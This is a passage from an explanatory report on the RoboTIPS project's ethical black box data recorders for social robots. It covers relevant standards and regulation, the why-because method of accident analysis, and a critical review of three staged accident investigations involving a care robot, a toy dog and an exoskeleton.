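The IEEE did finish its transparency standard, IEEE 7001-2021, which came from the working group that Winfield chaired. It sets measurable levels of transparency for different groups of people, including accident investigators. A developer might use IEEE 7001 to decide how much an investigator should be able to find out, and the EBB draft to decide what to log.

The EU's AI Act comes closer to the legal requirement that Winfield wanted. It requires high-risk AI systems to log events automatically, though it does not prescribe a format and many social robots may not count as high-risk. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028. The date depends on whether the AI is part of a product that EU safety law already covers.

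The Act also requires companies to keep the logs they control for at least six months. An EBB that overwrites itself after a day would not meet that requirement on its own. The company would have to copy the relevant data elsewhere before it was overwritten. If that data included sound or images, recordings from inside someone's home would end up on the company's computers.

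## Three staged accidents and their investigation

Investigating an accident takes a procedure as well as a recorder. *Robot Accident Investigation* sets out a procedure for social robots, which the team adapted from aviation and healthcare. Investigators ask what happened, why it happened and how to prevent it in future.

They ask these questions to learn, and leave it to others to assign blame. In aviation, investigators may use the information they collect after a major accident only to improve safety, not to help anyone punish a pilot or sue an airline. People speak more openly when their answers can't be used against them, which is also why airlines and hospitals often keep their safety staff separate from line managers. This protection is hard to reconcile with the project's other aims. Winfield and Jirotka had justified the recorder partly as a way to establish who was responsible,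 and an injured person's family may want compensation. Letting courts use the log would give manufacturers and witnesses a reason to withhold information, but keeping it out of court would deprive the family of its best evidence. The team did not say which aim should take priority.

To answer the second question, the team chose "why-because" analysis, a method developed by Peter Ladkin and colleagues. The investigators first establish the facts, including things that should have happened but did not. They then put the accident at the top of a diagram and work downwards, asking why each event occurred. To check whether one event caused another, they ask whether the second would have happened without the first.

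### Rose's fall

The team illustrated the method with a longer version of Winfield's story about the woman found on her floor, now named Rose. Rose remembers climbing on a chair to reach a high cupboard and slipping. She had forgotten to put on her fall-alarm bracelet and was too weak after the fall to call out to a robot more than two metres away. A cleaner wiped the robot with disinfectant during each weekly visit, as the retirement complex required. The recorder shows that the robot kept losing its connection to the hub that linked it to the flat's sensors, and that it had asked aloud for help with this. Its cameras and navigation sensors were producing bad data, and it had no record of the fall.

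The investigators conclude that there were two accidents. The robot did not cause the first, Rose's fall. The second was its failure to raise the alarm, which it could have done in four ways:

- It could have heard Rose calling, but it was too far away, probably because it didn't know where she was without the hub.
- It could have detected the fall itself, but disinfectant had almost certainly damaged its sensors.
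- The flat's sensors could have detected the fall, but their data had to go through the hub.
- Rose's bracelet could have alerted it, but she wasn't wearing it, and its signal also went through the hub.

The investigators recommend giving the robot a backup mobile connection and having it report a lost connection to an engineer instead of to Rose, who probably did not understand the problem. They also recommend enabling the hub to make emergency calls by landline. Finally, they suggest using more sensitive microphones, adding a daily reminder about the bracelet and no longer using the disinfectant.

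The disinfectant is hard to judge by the why-because test. With undamaged sensors the robot might have detected the fall, but it still could not have called anyone without the hub. Strictly, then, the sensor damage did not cause the missing alarm, though any engineer would want to fix it. The team kept the damage in the diagram and put the disinfectant last in the recommendations, which seems sensible but doesn't follow from the test alone.

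The team invented the accident, the evidence and the solution, so the case illustrates the method but can't test it. The team also left out the bruises on the woman's legs, which were the main reason in Winfield's original story to suspect that the robot had hit her.

For a real accident, the team proposed five investigators: an independent leader with experience of accidents, an independent expert on human-robot interaction, another on robot hardware and software, a senior manager from the place where it happened, and a senior engineer from the manufacturer. The manager would know the most about the building and the engineer the most about the robot, but their employers might be at fault. In Rose's case, the manager would be judging the complex's own cleaning rules.

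### How the team staged an accident

Engineers have long used dummies in vehicle crash tests, but the team used human volunteers so that investigators could interview them. Winfield and colleagues describe the full method in their 2024 paper on the exoskeleton trial.

The volunteer playing the victim knows the whole scenario, so that nothing in it frightens or endangers them. The other volunteers know only their own roles. They wait in a side room until the stage manager calls them, then see the accident or its aftermath for the first time and improvise. If the script includes an injury, the stage manager pauses the action and helps the victim into position. Two investigators arrive later that day, knowing only what type of robot was involved. They inspect the scene, interview the witnesses and examine the log.

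Winfield and colleagues argue that although the accident is simulated, the investigation is real because the investigators have a real problem to solve. They concede that an inquiry into an actual accident would have a larger team and take weeks or months. The testimony is only partly real. A volunteer who finds the victim on the floor remembers doing so, but has to take anything the character did earlier, such as cleaning the robot, from the briefing or make it up.

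The team had tried out the witness's role online while the pandemic kept the laboratory closed. *Role-Play as Responsible Robotics* (Webb, Dumitru and colleagues, 2021) describes interviews with 22 people, held by video call in November 2020. Each participant played Rose's 70-year-old neighbour, while a researcher narrated the story over drawings and asked what they wanted to do. On finding Rose, they could question her robot, but it would only reply that it could not connect to the internet and ask for help. The researcher then moved the story to the next day and, playing the manager of the complex, asked what they had seen.

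Everyone tried to get medical help for Rose, and 19 of the 22 mentioned the robot without prompting when they described the room. Minutes later, however, several did not recall that the robot had spoken or moved towards them, even when the researcher asked about it. This supports recording a robot's speech and movements, since witnesses may not remember them. But Webb and colleagues did not say exactly how many participants failed to recall these actions, and a person looking at a drawing on a screen may pay less attention than one standing next to a robot.

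The participants may also have been trying to please the researchers. Only two thought to check whether Rose's door was unlocked, while several went to fetch their own robot first, perhaps because they knew the study was about robots. Sixteen of the 22 were under 36, and all were graduates or undergraduates. Webb and colleagues presented the study mainly as a test of the interview method, and planned to leave a longer gap before asking people what they remembered.

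### The care robot

The first staged accident was based on Rose's story and used a Pepper robot. The team ran a pilot on 7 April 2022 in the Bristol Robotics Laboratory's assisted living studio, which is fitted out as a home. Winfield described the scene in a blog post a few days later. The victim lay on the kitchen floor beside an overturned chair while Pepper moved around aimlessly. The other characters were a neighbour, a paramedic, a cleaner and the manager of the housing complex.

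The plan that Winkle and colleagues published in 2020 was stricter than the pilot. They intended to hire an actor to play an 85-year-old woman, recruit a healthcare professional as the paramedic and someone from outside robotics as the neighbour, and use no project researchers as investigators. In the pilot, five men from the laboratory played all the parts, so the character Rose became Ross. The investigators, Kunze and Grieman, both worked with the project, though they did not know in advance what would happen. These compromises are reasonable in a rehearsal, but they make the result weak evidence.

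Kunze and Grieman worked out the robot's part in the accident from the log and the witnesses' sometimes unreliable accounts, and recommended some operational changes. Winfield did not reveal their findings because the team planned to repeat the scenario with new volunteers, who might read the blog. But the team had published a very similar case, with its solution, two years earlier. An investigator who had read that paper would have had a considerable advantage, unless the staged version had a different answer.

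The full event took place at the laboratory on 15 July 2022. RoboTIPS reported that five volunteers acted out the accident with a Pepper running a fixed program. One of the two investigators was an expert in accident investigation and the other in robot safety, which was closer to the original plan. They inspected the scene, questioned the witnesses and examined the log, and again correctly identified the robot's part in the accident.

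The RoboTIPS team promised a full report in an open-access journal "soon", but as of December 2026 none appears to have come out. So outsiders don't know what the robot did, what the log contained or how much it helped.

### The toy dog

The second trial was about psychological harm. After a dress rehearsal in April 2023, the team held it at Oxford's Responsible Technology Institute on 21 June. In the story, a young girl's attachment to her robot dog becomes an addiction and a source of stress. One of several causes is a software virus that changes the dog's behaviour.

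The team staged only the investigation, for ethical and practical reasons. This was right, since nobody should distress a child to test a data recorder, but it made the trial less realistic because the witnesses had no accident to remember or misremember. RoboTIPS doesn't explain in its account how the team produced the log. It names 11 people who took part in the rehearsal or the event, including Carl Macrae, Helena Webb and Tyler Reinmund, who had all worked with the project, but doesn't say who played which role.

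The investigators used the log and the testimony to find out why the dog had misbehaved, which is easier than finding out why the girl was distressed. A log might show that the dog began demanding attention at night, but not whether this upset her more than trouble at school did. To find that out, an investigator would need to talk to her, her family and probably a psychologist.

The RoboTIPS team thought the trial also showed the risks of treating robots as if they were alive, which can affect testimony as well as users. In *On Robots with Reasoning Capabilities and Human-like Appearance and Behaviour*, Salvini, Pattinson and colleagues reported a preliminary finding from interviews with the project's investigators that witnesses tend to describe social robots as they would people or animals. A witness might call a robot "shy", whereas a pilot would be unlikely to call a flight control system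 aggressive. An investigator who hears that a robot was shy has to find out what it physically did, and the log could help.

No full report of the toy dog trial appears to be public either. At the Paris conference in February 2025, Salvini, Winfield and Jirotka presented work on using data recorders to investigate psychological accidents, but the full paper does not seem to be available.

### From a driverless car to an exoskeleton

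The third accident was supposed to involve a driverless car. After the toy dog trial, RoboTIPS announced a switch to bionic prostheses, but the team eventually used the Tribonix exoskeleton. It doesn't appear to have explained either change. A car crash would have been hard to stage safely, and the project had no carmaker among its known partners, while Tribonix had an office on the university's campus in Bristol.

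The change removed a setting in which a recorder could matter most. Salvini and colleagues discuss the "Molly problem", in which an empty self-driving car hits a girl and nobody sees it happen. In a survey they cite, 73% of respondents expected a ban on driving software that could not recall such a collision. All three RoboTIPS trials, by contrast, had several human witnesses.

The exoskeleton trial took place at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory on 21 February 2024, in a room set up as a warehouse. It is the only one of the three trials with a detailed published account. The exoskeleton weighs 6.2 kilograms and powers the elbows to help the wearer carry up to 6 kilograms. Student volunteers played most of the parts. Appolinaire Etoundi, who co-wrote the published account, played the manufacturer's expert.

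In the story, Paul wears the exoskeleton to put boxes on high shelves while Mike supervises. They argue and scuffle, and Mike falls and hurts his back. Mike says Paul used the machine's strength to push him, which Paul denies. Mike goes home, and Paul ignores advice to take a break and carries on unsupervised. A box falls on his face and knocks him unconscious. Paul later says the exoskeleton stopped responding and kept him from protecting his face. The senior manager thinks Paul was upset and made a wrong movement.

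Macrae led the investigation with Jack Hughes. They inspected the scene and the exoskeleton, interviewed six people and then examined the log. The recorder normally stored 12 values every second, but an unplanned fault that day stopped it from capturing anything from the muscle sensors. It still had the data from the elbows, including their temperature.

Without the muscle data, the investigators could not establish whether Paul had pushed Mike. The log showed no movement of the exoskeleton's arms during the scuffle, which suggests that he might not have. Winfield and colleagues rated their confidence in this finding "low". Another manuscript of the paper, apparently an earlier one, has "reasonable", so the rating seems to be a matter of judgement. "Low" is the better description, because a shove can take less than a second and so could fall between two log records, and someone can push from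 the shoulder without bending the elbows much.

The investigators were highly confident about Paul's accident. All the values in the log fell to zero when he fell, and they concluded that the exoskeleton had lost power while he was lifting a box, which matched the script. The log supported Paul's account over the manager's, and this is the best published example of the recorder helping to settle a dispute. For safety, however, the team had cut the power when he was not moving a box, so the conclusion that the power failed during a lift probably came from the testimony.

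Winfield and colleagues call the zeros "clear and unambiguous evidence" of a power failure. Later in the paper, they report a suggestion from the debriefing that the recorder should keep a "heartbeat", a regular record that the robot is switched on and working. They explain that a log full of zeros could mean either a robot failure or a recorder fault.

A motor's temperature can't drop to zero in a second, so the zeros probably meant that real readings had stopped reaching the log. A lost Bluetooth connection might have looked the same as a power failure, and the recorder had already failed to capture the muscle data that day. But the log and the testimony together gave the investigators good reason to suspect a power failure. Paul said that the machine had stopped responding, and in the script the paramedic finds its arm too stiff to move. A heartbeat signal from the robot would also stop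 if the connection failed, so the recorder would need to log its own condition as well.

The investigators made four recommendations:

- Co-workers must keep a minimum distance from anyone wearing the exoskeleton.
- Workers must obey a senior manager's instruction to stop or to wait for a supervisor.
- The exoskeleton needs a fail-safe so that it can't freeze under load when the power fails.
- It should have an alarm to warn the wearer if the muscle sensors fail.

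The first two recommendations did not depend on a log. The third follows from the power failure the team had scripted, and the fourth from the unplanned fault. It isn't clear whether the sensors had failed or only the recording of their data, and an alarm on the sensors would help only if the sensors had failed.

In the debriefing, the investigators said they should have looked at the log before interviewing anyone, because they could then have asked more specific questions. They also saw a danger in this, since a log can be persuasive even though it records only part of what happened. Salvini and colleagues similarly warn that judges and investigators may too readily trust a robot's explanation of its own actions, even though an explanation produced after the event may not match how the software made its decision.

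### Repeatability and comparison

Winfield and colleagues concluded that the recorder had a "critical role" in supporting the investigation. The trials can't show how much it helped, because no investigators worked without one. The team could have tested this by giving two pairs of investigators the same scene and witnesses and letting only one pair see the log. In the exoskeleton trial, investigators without the log might still have suspected a power failure from Paul's account and the stiff arm.

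There were also only three trials, and the people who wrote the scenarios decided whether the investigators had got them right. Some of the investigators were close to the project. Macrae was an obvious choice to lead the exoskeleton inquiry because he is an authority on accident investigation, but he had co-written both the investigation framework and the 2020 plan that ruled out project researchers as investigators.

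Winfield and colleagues accept that their trials lack the strict repeatability of a scientific experiment, and reply that the same is true of any experiment with real robots and real people. This is a fair answer to anyone who expects identical performances. But other researchers in the field deal with the variation by testing many people and comparing groups, as Omeiza and colleagues did with 39 passengers, and RoboTIPS did neither in its staged accidents.

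The faults were also relatively simple. Pepper followed a fixed program, a virus had altered the toy dog's behaviour, and the exoskeleton lost power. The team had argued that investigators need the recorder to find out why a robot decided to do what it did. None of the published accounts describes a robot whose own software made a bad decision, so that use of the recorder remains largely untested.
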